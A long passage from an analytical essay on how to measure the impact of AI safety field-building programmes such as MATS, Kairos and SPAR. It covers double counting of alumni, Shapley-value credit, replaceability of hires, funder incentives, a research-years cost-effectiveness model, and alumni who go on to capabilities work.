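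On average, the same participants rated their confidence in the subject of language-model evaluation at 3.9 out of 10 before the course and 7.5 after it, with similar rises in other subjects. Their confidence in specific tasks of designing such evaluations rose from 4.2 to 9.0. People usually feel more confident after four weeks on a subject, and many will have learned a lot, but confidence is a poor measure of skill because beginners often don't know enough to judge how much they are missing. ARENA could test whether participants had improved by setting the same practical exercise on the first and last days and having someone mark the answers without knowing which day they came from. It would also need a comparison with people learning alone to show how much faster participants had improved.

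## How much credit belongs to each programme, and would the job have been filled?

MATS could not say how much it had added to the field even if it knew exactly what each fellow would have done without the programme. Other programmes may have been just as necessary to the same careers, and the jobs MATS fellows took might otherwise have gone to someone equally good.

### One person, several programmes

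The software developer who went through four programmes on the way into AI safety can be counted in all four alumni totals, but is still one researcher. Clay's LinkedIn data suggest that such overlap is common. Of the 647 fellowship alumni he found, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one after, so at least 13 had done others both before and after.

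The largest overlaps, of 13 people each, are between MATS and SPAR, a part-time research programme, and between GovAI's governance fellowship and the ERA fellowship. MATS also shares nine people with AI Safety Camp and seven with ARENA. GovAI shares nine with IAPS, a policy institute, and seven with Talos. ERA often comes first. Of its 84 alumni, 17 went on to another fellowship, while eight had already done one.

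The alumni counts for the nine fellowships in Clay's table add up to 665, which is 18 more than his total, presumably because some people appear under two fellowships. The real overlap must be larger, because Clay found nine links between GovAI and IAPS, yet only four of the 12 IAPS alumni in his table had done any other fellowship. He seems to have listed most people only once. Counting introductory courses and careers advice, which aren't fellowships, would add still more overlap.

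A second fellowship isn't necessarily a waste. One reader of Clay's results pointed out that some people may need six months of funding and mentoring to change career where others need three. But adding up the programmes' totals doesn't give the number of people they have trained between them.

### How one career becomes three

Suppose a course gets a student interested in AI safety, an adviser persuades her to apply for a fellowship, and the fellowship leads to a research job. If any one of the three had been missing, she would have become an accountant. An evaluator could therefore truthfully credit each of them with her whole career, but adding up those credits would count one career as three.

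Joey Savoie's *Triple counting impact in EA* (2018) warned effective altruist organisations about each claiming full credit for the same result. In his example, four organisations each spend $500 on attracting the same donor, who gives $1,000. Each reports raising two dollars for every dollar it spent, although together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000. Savoie thought the same thing happened when organisations counted careers, and that even honest ones would be tempted to report high figures. He wanted them to publish their methods and use more similar ones, but thought the real solution was an independent evaluator.

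The three claims can all be true. As *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* explains, if four organisations are all necessary for some benefit, each has a counterfactual impact equal to the whole benefit, and so do the four together. The course's figure compares the actual world with one missing only the course, and the fellowship's figure compares it with one missing only the fellowship. Because these are different comparisons, adding the results makes no sense.

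Donors can still overpay this way. Suppose a donor would pay up to $100,000 for one more researcher, and the course, the adviser and the fellowship each spend $40,000 for every researcher they help to produce. Each looks worth funding on its own, but a donor who funds all three pays $120,000 for one researcher. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* suggests treating such groups as a single organisation and comparing their combined costs with the value of the one career. It adds that this is the wrong test when some of the money is already spent. If the course and the adviser will continue either way, funding the fellowship adds a researcher for $40,000.

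80,000 Hours also thinks organisations rarely overclaim enough for double counting to matter, because most assume that much of their impact would have happened anyway. It usually modelled its own effect on a career as a speed-up of one to three years, but Cotra's check makes that less reassuring.

Programmes can also get too little credit in total. If the student attended two fellowships and either alone would have been enough, removing one changes nothing, so each has a counterfactual effect of zero. But if a donor stopped funding both for that reason, the field would lose the researcher.

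### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, is a way of dividing a joint result among the people or organisations that produced it. Imagine the programmes arriving one at a time, and note how much the result improves when each one arrives. A programme's Shapley value is its average improvement over every possible order of arrival:

credit for *i* = average over all orders of [*v*(those before *i*, plus *i*) − *v*(those before *i*)]

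Here *v* is the number of careers that a given group of programmes would produce.

| What the career required | Counterfactual effects | Their sum | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course, adviser and fellowship | 1 each | 3 | ⅓ each |
| Either of two fellowships | 0 each | 0 | ½ each |
| Course, then either of two fellowships | Course 1, fellowships 0 | 1 | Course ⅔, fellowships ⅙ each |

A course and two fellowships can arrive in six possible orders. In four of them, at least one fellowship is already there when the course arrives, so the course completes the career. Each fellowship completes it in one of the other two. The counterfactual effects in that row happen to add up to one, but the fellowships get no credit, even though the student needed one of them.

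Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that Shapley shares measure impact better than counterfactuals do. They always add up to the total, programmes that contribute equally get equal credit, and nobody gains by arriving last and claiming all the credit. He also thinks they give organisations better incentives. In one of his examples, twenty people can either join a project worth 100 that needs all of them, or each do something worth 10 alone. The counterfactual measure credits each person with 100 for joining, so everyone joins and the total is 100. Each person's Shapley share of the joint project is only 5, so everyone works alone and the total is 200.

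Sempere acknowledges that the shares depend on how an evaluator groups the contributors. If MATS were one of three necessary programmes, it would get a third of the credit. If it then made its recruitment team a separate organisation, each of the four organisations would get a quarter, so MATS's original staff would get half the credit in total for the same work. The student, her mentor, the funder and the employer were also necessary, and including them would reduce every programme's share.

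The calculation also needs information that nobody has. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, consider two farmers moving a rock that neither could lift alone. They agree that the Shapley value is in principle the right way to assess such work, but argue that donors to aid charities never know enough to apply it. Field-builders have the same problem, because three programmes can combine in eight ways, including none of them, and an evaluator sees only one.

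Even with perfect information, a share of the credit can mislead someone deciding what to do next. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) restates an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit. If two people must both act to save two lives, and each would act whatever the other did, then each should count their own action as saving two lives, because both lives would be lost without it.

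The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar objection to Sempere. Suppose a project is worth 15 if two donors both pay for it, and one has already paid. The second donor can complete it, which adds 15, or fund something else worth 10. The second donor's half of the credit for completing it is 7.5, so a donor who compared shares would choose the 10 and do less good. Ord suggested treating settled decisions as fixed and dividing credit only among people who are still deciding. Sempere's later *Shapley values II* (2020) discusses Parfit's arguments and describes cases in which the Shapley value is ambiguous or unintuitive.

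Some defenders of Shapley values reply that other funders' decisions are rarely settled, because funders adjust their budgets each year in response to each other. That is a fair point about Coefficient Giving, which probably supplies more than half of the philanthropic money in AI safety. If it stops funding a course, the fellowships that recruit from the course will change their plans too.

A debate under *Cooperative or competitive altruism* produced an example in which both measures lead to bad decisions. Three teams could each spend 2 on a project with an independent 50% chance of success, and success is worth 8 however many teams achieve it. The expected value after costs is 2 if one or two teams run, but 1 if all three do. If each team assumes that the other two will go ahead, its own effort adds only 1, which is less than its cost, so all three drop out and achieve nothing. But each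 team's Shapley share is about 2.3, so if teams go ahead whenever their share covers their costs, all three will run.

The solution is to compare the totals for one, two and three teams and then agree who will stand down. A large funder could do the same with fellowships that compete for similar applicants. It would ask how many more researchers the field would get from three fellowships than from two, and would not need to decide how much credit each one deserves.

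### Would somebody else have taken the job?

Replaceability is the extent to which another candidate would have done a job as well if the person hired had not taken it. It was one of 80,000 Hours' main ideas when the organisation began. 80,000 Hours gave the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations but saves far fewer than 100 extra lives, because another surgeon would have performed most of them.

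*Doing good together* explains the calculation with two candidates, Amy and Bob. If Amy takes a job that Bob would otherwise have got, she adds the difference between her work and his, plus whatever Bob does instead. 80,000 Hours thinks people often forget the last part when they decide not to apply for a job because someone else will do it.

In this example with invented numbers, a fellowship gets Amy a safety job where she does 10 units of useful work a year. Without the fellowship, she would have worked outside the field and Bob would have done 8 units a year in the same job.

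| If Amy had not taken the job | What happens because she did | Units added per year |
|---|---|---|
| It would have stayed empty | Nobody loses a job | 10 |
| Bob would have taken it | Bob leaves the field | 2 |
| Bob would have taken it | Bob does 6 units in a safety job that would have stayed empty | 8 |
| Bob would have taken it | Bob does 6 units in a safety job in which Carol would have done 5, and Carol leaves the field | 3 |

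A placement rate counts Amy once in every row, but the fellowship's contribution depends mostly on where the chain of displaced candidates ends. The field gains nearly a whole job if the chain ends with someone filling a post that would have stayed empty, but the gain may be small if it ends with someone leaving the field. If Bob joins a team that makes AI more powerful, people who think such work is harmful might judge the overall effect to be negative.

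By 2015, 80,000 Hours had come to think replaceability mattered less than it had previously believed. One reason, according to *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think* (2015), is that employers often leave a skilled job empty when their chosen candidate turns it down, because they have no suitable substitute.

Alternatively, a substitute may exist but be much worse. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) used a spreadsheet to simulate groups of applicants. When ability followed a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap between the best two applicants shrank as the group grew, and levelled off at about 0.3 standard deviations. When ability followed a log-normal distribution, in which a few people are far better than the rest, the gap widened with more applicants, so a larger pool could make the top applicant harder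 to replace.

80,000 Hours was very unsure which distribution fits real jobs, and found that mistakes in judging applicants would narrow the gap. The same model implies that many successful applicants are easy to replace. If an employer hires ten people at once from a log-normal group, the gap between the tenth and the eleventh is only a twentieth of the gap between the top two. So when a safety team hires ten people in one round, the fellowship that trained the tenth may have added very little, even if the best hire is irreplaceable.

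There is hardly any direct evidence on the size of the gap. In one survey of organisations connected with effective altruism, respondents put the difference between their first choice and the runner-up at about a third of the position's total value. If so, an organisation should be about as happy with its first choice working two-thirds of the time as with the runner-up working full-time. There were only seven respondents, and they had seen their first choice at work but knew the runner-up only as an applicant. A critic of the survey added that an employer who repeated the hiring process with different questions might well pick someone else. The true gap is probably smaller, at least for junior jobs.

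### Which jobs are hard to fill?

In April 2026, a fieldbuilder reviewed about three years of public material on hiring in AI safety. They found plenty of routes into the field for junior researchers but too few senior researchers to supervise them. Research managers, who look after researchers and their projects, seemed particularly hard to find, although they don't need to be outstanding researchers.

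John Teichman of MATS had interviewed hiring managers and reached a similar conclusion. Because organisations have so few experienced researchers, they are extremely selective about juniors and look for people who can contribute without much supervision. The review also predicted that recent progress in AI would reduce demand for junior staff.

Operations jobs, such as running programmes or managing an office, are among the hardest to fill. Organisations can usually recruit for finance and legal work from outside AI safety, but for many other posts they want people who already know the field. Heads of operations and chiefs of staff seem to be in shortest supply. Employers want both long professional experience and a commitment to AI safety, but mostly find applicants with only one of the two. Leaving such a post empty can stop an organisation from hiring anyone else.

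The reviewer had been in the field for only four months and relied heavily on what MATS and a few grantmakers had published. There was very little recent public information on policy jobs, though some unpublished data suggested a need for people who combine technical and policy knowledge. The evidence is strong enough to say that a junior researcher is usually easier to replace than a research manager, but not to estimate how replaceable either one is.

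Supervision makes the difference larger. Suppose an organisation has money for more staff, but its only research manager can supervise just four juniors and already does. If a programme sends it a fifth good junior, that junior can only displace one of the four. If the programme sends a second manager instead, the organisation can hire four more juniors. A placement rate counts the manager and the fifth junior as one placement each. The comparison is a little unfair to programmes for juniors, because some of their alumni will be managers in a few years if they stay in the field.

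A post may stay empty even when someone could fill it. Another set of interviews in 2026, with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety and seven people involved in hiring, found posts that stayed open for months despite hundreds of applications. One organisation received 670 applications for a job in special projects. Some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. One candidate for a post managing a small team went through eight stages in eight months. Yet one hiring manager regularly found at least 20 applicants in a round who seemed ready to go straight to the next stage.

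These accounts suggest that posts go unfilled for two reasons. If no applicant can do the work, a programme that trains someone to do it fills a post that would otherwise have stayed empty. If 20 people could do it but the employer can't tell which of them to trust, training a twenty-first won't help much, because the employer needs better information about the people who have already applied.

### Screening as a benefit

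Fellowships can provide some of that information. A programme that has tested its participants may save an employer a lot of work, even if the employer would eventually have found someone just as good. Placement rates don't measure this benefit, and neither do estimates of replaceability based only on who got the job.

Screening applicants takes considerable work. People in the 2026 interviews described employers spending from 30 seconds on a CV to about five minutes on a candidate. At those rates, 670 applications would take roughly six to 56 hours before the first interview. Tests and trials add to that. In 2019, 80,000 Hours said it gave everyone a trial before hiring them, which took days of both sides' time.

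CVs are also a poor guide to how well someone will do the job. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously suitable background excelled. A mentor who has supervised a fellow for ten weeks has seen far more of their work than a recruiter will, and can tell an employer whether the fellow finishes projects and notices their own mistakes.

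But a ten-week fellowship is an expensive way to screen candidates. At MATS's current rate, the stipend is about $11,500 per fellow, before the cost of staff and computing. Programmes also have to choose their participants, and those that receive thousands of applications can spend only a short time on each. Some of the screening has therefore moved from employers to programmes without becoming easier. If screening were the only benefit, a paid work test accepted by several employers would probably be cheaper. But fellows also learn and produce research, so screening doesn't have to justify the whole cost.

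To measure the benefit, employers could record how many staff hours they spent on each hire, how long the post stayed open, and how a manager rated the person's work a year later. They could then compare fellowship alumni with other hires in similar jobs. If alumni took fewer hours to hire and did equally good work, that would be some evidence that screening helps, but they might have been easier to judge even without the fellowship.

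A fairer test would keep the candidates the same and vary what employers know about them. With the candidates' consent, a programme could choose half of its job-seeking alumni at random and send employers a mentor's detailed assessment of each. All the alumni would still name the fellowship on their CVs, so any difference in hiring time or later performance should come from the assessment. Employers would also need to record how many people without a fellowship they interviewed, because they could save time by ignoring equally good candidates from that group.

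Assessments could save a lot of time for senior researchers, whom the field finds hardest to recruit. If an assessment saved them 60 hours per hire, 30 hires would save 1,800 hours, or about 45 working weeks.

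## Does counting people reward recruitment over research quality?

If the field is short of experienced researchers' time, a programme can double the number of people it trains without producing much more research. Critics say that counting people encourages programmes to do this. They are right only if somebody rewards programmes for the numbers and the extra recruits leave the field worse off in some way.

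### Do funders pay for numbers?

Coefficient Giving's field-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025, according to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, an essay by team member Asya Bergal. The team's surveys give some idea of how it judges the programmes it funds.

In 2020, the funder, then called Open Philanthropy, asked advisers in AI safety and several other fields to name people whose careers looked especially valuable, rather than starting from programmes' lists of alumni. The guideline was that an adviser should be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person in the field. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to take the survey, and 217 did.

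A small group of advisers then gave each respondent a weight based on how much good their career was likely to do. One person with a weight of 200 counted as much as two people with weights of 100. Most respondents had weights below 100, and a few had much larger ones. Respondents described what had helped them, and Open Philanthropy compared these influences by total weight as well as by number of people.

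Under this method, a course that had taught a thousand people would get no credit unless some of them were doing work the advisers valued. A larger course still has an advantage, because it has more chances to produce such people.

Open Philanthropy reported that OpenAI scored much higher with the weights than without them, because OpenAI's employees tended to have high weights and to say that their employer had increased their impact. The survey took place before some of those employees left and formed Anthropic. Someone who thinks OpenAI has made the world more dangerous might have given the same careers negative weights. Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that people with longer records tended to get higher weights, and that it would already change some of the weights. It kept them private, so nobody outside could check them.

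In a second survey, in 2023, 60% of the 329 respondents named a field-building programme or organisation that the team funded among the four most important influences on their careers. Respondents named university groups 82 times, 80,000 Hours 66 times and MATS only six times. The survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new. Bergal also warns that the team found some respondents through field-building organisations. She has since listed MATS among the team's biggest grantees, so the team can't have based its grants on these counts alone.

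How it makes individual grants is much less clear, partly because its detailed assessments of MATS remain unpublished. A commenter on the audit of 17 programmes pointed out that choosing the best available grant differs from measuring what a programme caused. A funder could choose grants well without knowing what effect the programmes had.

Less is public about how other funders judge programmes. Someone at Manifund, a funding platform, said it had tried only very briefly to estimate the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work and lacked people with the skills to do more. A grantmaker who read Clay's study of fellowship alumni said they found such programmes "a bit puzzling" to evaluate. Coefficient Giving also has a smaller fund for effective giving and careers, which has made over 60 grants since 2022. Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026) lists research into better ways to evaluate impact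 as one of the fund's four areas.

Funders who are short of time could come to rely on simple numbers. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that a new member of its AI teams would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. Someone responsible for that much money can't investigate every claim in depth, but they can read a count of alumni in a minute. But they may also rely on applicants' reputations, and one commenter on the audit thought that much AI safety funding works this way.

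The evaluator behind the audit thought that better-funded programmes disclose less about their results. If that is true, it is evidence against the critics, because programmes that won grants with their published counts would have good reason to publish more of them.

### The $50 million for Kairos

Kairos runs SPAR and workshops, and supports university groups. The evaluator suggested that it had raised $50 million based on a quick look at about 80 people. In its announcement, Kairos (2026) mentions both the 80 people and the money, which comes from Coefficient Giving and covers two years, but doesn't say that one led to the other.

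The 80 are former participants who now work full time at what Kairos considers core AI safety organisations. Kairos reviewed all its past programme data, used an AI agent to find where people worked, and then checked each case by hand. It believes it deserves most of the credit for a large fraction of them, partly because many had not taken part in any other organisation's programmes. It also surveys participants before and after its programmes.

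This count is stricter than the one in an earlier Kairos job advertisement, which said that it had trained over 600 people in its first year. By these figures, fewer than 14% of the people it has trained were in such jobs, though many of the others were probably still students. Kairos put the smaller and more informative number in its funding announcement, which is not what I'd expect from an organisation whose main funder pays for volume.

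Kairos did grow at first by taking more participants. It had only three staff in January 2026 and favoured programmes that could add participants cheaply. SPAR has grown fivefold since Kairos took it over, and Kairos expected SPAR's latest round to accept well over 500 people. With the new money, Kairos plans to keep growing but to stop minimising what SPAR spends on each participant, for example on computing. It is hiring research managers to support less experienced mentors. One supportive reader worried that Kairos was starting too many new projects at once.

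Kairos thanks Coefficient Giving for pushing it to be ambitious and for helping to shape its strategy. A funder this involved knows far more about an organisation than its headcount, but when it evaluates the organisation, it is also partly judging its own plan.

Growth seems to help a programme get funded, as it would in most fields, and counts are one way to show growth. But no public evidence shows that a funder pays per person trained, or that a programme has lowered its standards to train more people. The best-documented case of a count distorting a field-builder's work is the target that 80,000 Hours set for itself in 2017.

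### When a larger cohort produces less research

Even without such a reward, programmes could be growing at the expense of research. The worry is greatest if impact is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people account for most of it. One organiser at ML4Good, which typically accepts about 15 people for a bootcamp, has the impression that the best three often achieve more than the other 12 combined. Kairos also assumes a heavy tail, and pays most attention to roughly the top tenth of SPAR participants and the top 30% of the students in its programme for university organisers.

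Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fellowship's mentors can offer 80 hours a week in total. It can admit 20 fellows, who get four hours each, or 40, who get two. With four hours of mentoring, two exceptional fellows among the first 20 would each produce 50 units of research, and every other fellow would produce two. Halving the mentoring reduces everybody's output by 30%, and 80% of fellows find safety jobs either way.

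| | 20 fellows | 40 fellows | 40 fellows, with a third exceptional person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentoring per fellow | 4 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Fellows placed | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| Research if everyone had four hours | 136 | 176 | 224 |
| Research actually produced | 136 | 123 | 157 |

The cohort of 40 places twice as many people as the cohort of 20 but produces about 10% less research. The 20 extra fellows would add 28 units of research, but the original 20 would produce 41 fewer.

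The heavy tail matters a great deal here. If the same 136 units came equally from all 20 fellows, and the next 20 were just as good, the larger cohort would produce 190. The general rule is that expansion pays if

loss from thinner mentoring < extra fellows' share of everyone's potential research

In the table's second column, the extra fellows account for 40 of the 176 units, so the larger cohort does worse if the loss exceeds 23%. If everyone were equally productive, the larger cohort would do worse only if the loss exceeded 50%. Nobody has published a measurement of this loss for an AI safety fellowship, but a programme that varies the number of fellows per mentor could start to estimate it.

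The last column shows why a programme might still reasonably want a larger cohort. If its admissions staff can't tell who will be exceptional, admitting more people gives it more chances to find them. When one senior researcher looked back at 60 junior ones, the two who had done best had started with ratings of "somewhat above average" and "below average". But the ML4Good organiser could not recall anyone from the bottom tenth of those admitted ending up in the top tenth. If both accounts are right, adding a few people close to the admissions threshold makes more sense than lowering it a lot.

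Mentors can also divide their time unequally. If they spotted the two exceptional fellows early and kept giving them four hours each, the other 38 would share the remaining 72 hours, slightly less than two hours each. The cohort would then produce about 153 units, more than the small cohort. So the damage depends on mentors being unable to tell who benefits most from their time, or being unwilling to favour those fellows.

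At MATS, the mentors make it harder to lower the admissions standard. Kidd describes them, not the fellows, as MATS's main clients. They volunteer their time and choose which fellows to take, and he says the best mentors want only the best fellows. He also thinks strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows, and gives the risk of wasting their time as a reason not to experiment with admissions. MATS could still grow by recruiting weaker mentors, and its headcount would not reflect the drop in mentor quality.

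### Too many fellows, or too few?

The fieldbuilder who reviewed hiring in April 2026 expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to graduate from AI safety research programmes that year, about twice McAleese's 2025 headcount for the whole field. Both numbers are rough, but the field can hardly supervise this many newcomers closely.

Suppose 1,000 of the 2,000 want junior research jobs and one experienced researcher can supervise four of them. The field would need 250 supervisors who aren't already supervising other juniors, but McAleese counted only about 600 technical staff of all kinds. Many fellows will instead return to a degree, work independently or go into policy. But a programme that adds another hundred junior researchers enlarges the group that already has the most trouble finding supervision.

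In April 2026 Kairos argued that the field's biggest gap had shifted from researchers to generalists, who can run projects and organisations. It started a residency for generalists with Constellation, and MATS launched a track for founders and fieldbuilders. This suggests that these programmes care about more than the number of people they train, since they could have raised that number more easily by accepting more of the research applicants they were already turning away.

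The same fieldbuilder found that many research fellowships accept less than 3% of applicants. Other programmes are less selective. ARENA's summer 2026 bootcamp started with 27 of its 571 applicants, or just under 5%. SPAR received 6,000 applications for a round in which it expected to take well over 500 people, or at least 8%. BlueDot's 2022 course offered places to 342 of its 450 applicants, or 76%. We would expect this order if supervision limits how many people a programme can take, since an extra student on an online course takes up little of a senior researcher's time.

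A low acceptance rate is weaker evidence of high standards than it looks, because the rate also falls when more people apply. SPAR had only 2,400 applications six months earlier. If it had taken 500 people both times, its acceptance rate would have fallen from 21% to 8%. Kairos says the number of strong applicants also rose, but more slowly than the total. Programmes may also like a low rate because it makes them look prestigious.

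Unfilled places are better evidence, because a programme trying to maximise its headcount would fill them. According to the fieldbuilder, many fellowships tend to accept fewer people than they have room for, including at least a few of the 15–20 that prepare people for policy work. The ML4Good organiser says a programme might read 100 applications, find 15 people who meet a fixed standard and run a bootcamp for 15, although it would have accepted 25 if enough applicants had met the standard.

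The fieldbuilder had not yet published the research behind these findings, so we don't know how many places stay empty or why. Some mentors may find nobody whose interests match theirs. The fieldbuilder worries that programmes are too strict and probably reject many promising people.

I think the criticism that programmes put recruitment ahead of research quality fits cheap, open programmes better than selective fellowships, but recruiting many people does the least harm in the cheap programmes because they use so little mentoring. Programmes such as SPAR are harder to judge because they are large and also depend on mentors. It would help if they published how many hours each participant spent with a mentor and how much research experience the mentor had.

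### Weighting people by the research they do

A programme could also weight the people it counts, and even a crude weight for seniority would change the results. In the *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*, organisations connected with effective altruism valued filling a junior position, rather than leaving it empty, at about $272,000 on average, and a senior position at $1.45 million. On those figures, a programme that places two senior people does slightly more good than one that places ten juniors. These are employers' opinions averaged over very different jobs, but treating all placements as equal is still a strong assumption.

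The most detailed attempt is a model that the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published in 2023. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year. One unit is a year of full-time work done now by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. (Research on adversarial robustness tries to make AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them.) The expected number of units from one participant is

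*s* × *a* × ∫ *h*(*t*) *v*(*t*) *p*(*t*) *d*(*t*) *k*(*t*) d*t*, for *t* from 0 to 60 years

Here *s* is the value of the person's labour compared with a research scientist's, including the chance that they never become a researcher, and *a* is their ability. The other terms can change during a career:

- *h* is the amount of time spent on research
- *v* is the relevance of the topic
- *p* is productivity compared with the person's peak
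- *d* is a discount for later work
- *k* is the probability that the person still works in AI

The model calculates this with and without the programme, and the difference is the programme's benefit.

In the Center's simplest example, a $200,000 programme takes ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would work from year 2 to year 60. The programme leads them to study adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. All the other terms equal one. Each student therefore adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years, and the ten add 11.6, or 58 per million dollars.

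The Center then applied the full model to real programmes, such as a $50,000 scheme that pays undergraduates to do safety research.

| Assumptions added at each step | Research years from the stipends |
|---|---|
| The scheme's own cost and number of students | 28 |
| Realistic chances of each type of research job | 130 |
| Students' ability and the relevance of their topics | 900 |
| Changing productivity, people leaving AI, and a discount for later work | 17 |

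The final figure works out to 340 research years per million dollars. The Center's summer course in machine-learning safety, since discontinued, cost $330,000 and scored only 6.4 research years, or 19 per million dollars. The first step of the calculation implies that the course had about 55 students and the stipend scheme about 24. A headcount would therefore rank the course first, although its modeled research output is only about a third of the stipend scheme's. The ranking reverses mostly because of the step that adds students' chances of getting research jobs, which multiplies the stipends' total by more than four but the course's by only 1.4. The Center also thought the course did little to change which topics its students would work on.

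#### How much depends on the assumptions?

Assumptions that nobody has measured raise the total for the stipends to 900 and lower it to 17. The Center says most of its inputs are guesses made after a moment's thought and later adjusted for consistency. It valued a professor's labour at ten times a research scientist's, and an engineer's or doctoral student's at a tenth of a research scientist's. It also valued work on trojans, which are harmful behaviours hidden inside a model, at ten times work on adversarial robustness.

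The relevance of the research topic affects the estimates most. The Center thinks that two plausible views about which topics matter could lead to results a thousand times apart. For example, it estimated that a competition on detecting trojans had produced 390 research years per million dollars, and that a hypothetical competition on making AI systems averse to gaining power, with $15,000 less in prizes, would produce 9,900. Most of that gap comes from the Center's assumption that the second topic was more relevant, and only a little from the smaller budget.

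Discounting matters almost as much for students. The Center treats research done next year as 20% less valuable than research done now, because early work can shape a young field. At that rate, a year of research today is worth six years of research done eight years from now, roughly when a third-year undergraduate would finish a doctorate. If research instead becomes 20% more valuable each year, perhaps because better AI systems will be available to study, a year today is worth only 0.23 years then. The second assumption makes that student's work about 26 times as valuable as the first does.

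Changing the discount rate usually has little effect on the ranking of student programmes, because most of their participants start research at about the same time. It matters more for comparisons between students and working researchers. Other inputs have less effect. When the Center made sizeable changes to labour costs, fixed costs and students' job prospects, cost-effectiveness changed by less than a factor of about three.

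Some of the results are hard to believe. A social event at a machine-learning conference cost $5,200 and supposedly produced 150 research years, or 29,000 per million dollars. That is about 6,000 times the figure for the Atlas Fellowship, a $9 million programme for high-school students. I wouldn't reallocate funding based on that ratio, though a cheap social event can certainly introduce people who go on to do good work together. The Center itself says the results are a starting point for discussion.

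The model gives no value to work by politicians, lobbyists or military leaders, so a governance fellowship would score close to zero no matter how well it did. The Center suggested setting an exchange rate between research and other kinds of work, but choosing that rate would require another major judgement call.

Readers had trouble with the model too. One asked which inputs came from evidence and which from the Center for AI Safety's own views, and whether the Center had changed its programmes in response to the results. Another looked for the differences in ability in the published code and found that the ability settings were all equal to one. A reader of the Center's companion piece on programmes for professionals couldn't follow the calculations, but said they hadn't tried very hard.

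The unit spread a little. Someone who co-wrote the AI Safety Camp assessment used it to compare the camp with the Center's programmes, and thought that 333 research years per million dollars was similar to the figure for the summer course. The course's final figure is 19, but it was 270 before the discount for later work, so the writer may have read the wrong row. People rarely misread a headcount by a factor of ten, though headcounts have many faults.

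The model is still useful for finding out why two people disagree. If one donor prefers the stipends and another the summer course, they can use it to see whether they disagree about the students' ability, the topics or the value of early research. It is better for this than the points that 80,000 Hours used, which combined all such judgements into a single rating and drew nearly half their total from 21 entries. But neither score is reliable enough to use as a target.

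### Alumni who build more capable AI

Neither the headcount nor the Center's model accounts for people whose work might make things worse. Some alumni of safety programmes later work on AI capabilities, and critics count them as a harm.

Estimates of how many alumni work in capabilities vary widely. The share was 1.4% in MATS's 2024 survey. Clay's figure of 4.5% covers everyone at a frontier lab who was not explicitly on a safety team, so it may include people in areas such as policy or security. Someone at MATS later gave a ratio of eight alumni in safety jobs to one in capabilities. If about 80% of alumni work in safety, about 10% would be in capabilities, roughly seven times the share in the survey.

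Defenders reply that AI safety gains more from each recruit because the field is so much smaller than capabilities research. An example posted under *The case for AI safety capacity building work* starts with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If a programme then adds 500 people to each group, the totals become 10,500 and 1,500. The ratio improves from ten to one to seven to one, even though half the programme's alumni went into capabilities work.

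Whether the better ratio reduces risk depends on what makes AI safe. Suppose that dangerous AI arrives once capabilities researchers have done a fixed amount of work, *W*, and that safety depends on how much research is finished by then. With *C* capabilities researchers and *S* safety researchers, AI arrives after *W*/*C* years, so

safety research finished in time = *S* × *W*/*C*

In this model the ratio of *S* to *C* is exactly what matters. The table assumes that *W* is 100,000 years of work.

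| Who joins | Years until dangerous AI | Years of safety work finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10.0 | 10,000 |
| 500 to each side | 9.5 | 14,300 |
| 500 to safety, 63 to capabilities (about 8 to 1) | 9.9 | 14,900 |
| 500 to safety, and one person who founds a company that adds 5,000 capabilities researchers | 6.7 | 10,000 |

The defenders' argument is strong on these terms. A programme helps as long as it sends more than one person to safety for every ten it sends to capabilities, and eight to one is far better than that. The person at MATS thinks one typical safety researcher probably makes up for about 100 capabilities researchers. The argument also holds if much safety research is useless. Suppose only a fifth of the 500 safety recruits do work that helps, the rest in effect speed up AI, and the programme sends another 500 people straight into capabilities. The programme would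 still roughly break even.

But the model assumes that time is useful only for research. If governments need ten years to pass laws and negotiate treaties, sending 500 people to each side takes away nearly six months of those ten years, and the additional safety research may not make up for the loss. A reader of Kairos's announcement raised this point by asking what happens if political work is the real constraint and safety research mainly lets companies move faster.

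Safety research can speed up AI development. Companies use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, to make models better behaved, but it also makes them much more useful as products. People who work on AI safety still disagree about whether it has been good for safety. If every safety researcher sped up AI as much as a capabilities researcher does, adding 500 of each would still increase the amount of safety research finished in time, from about 9,100 years of work to 12,500, but dangerous AI would arrive nine months sooner.

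The ratio's other weakness is that it counts everyone equally, when capabilities work can have a heavy tail too. In the table's last row, one founder cancels out the work of 500 safety researchers. A critic of Bergal's essay argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of efforts to build a field around AI risk. The critic thought that if those companies count as results of field-building, it has probably done much more harm than good so far.

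Bergal replied that anyone who blames field-building for the labs should also credit it for the wider movement that worries about catastrophe. She doubts that the labs sped up AI enough to outweigh the movement's effect, and thinks a world without the movement would face the same risks less prepared. She also expects any such acceleration to be much smaller from now on, since AI attracts enormous amounts of money and talent anyway. Her last point seems right for an ordinary alumnus who joins a large lab, where someone else would probably have taken the job, but it is less reassuring about the rare person who starts a new lab.

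A placement rate would count the founder of a safety-minded AI company as a success whether the company later made AI safer or more dangerous. One critic of much current field-building instead judges programmes by the incentives people will face in their new roles. By this standard, a programme does well if it places people where their main job is to help others understand AI accurately, and badly if it places them where success means building stronger systems or gaining power for themselves.

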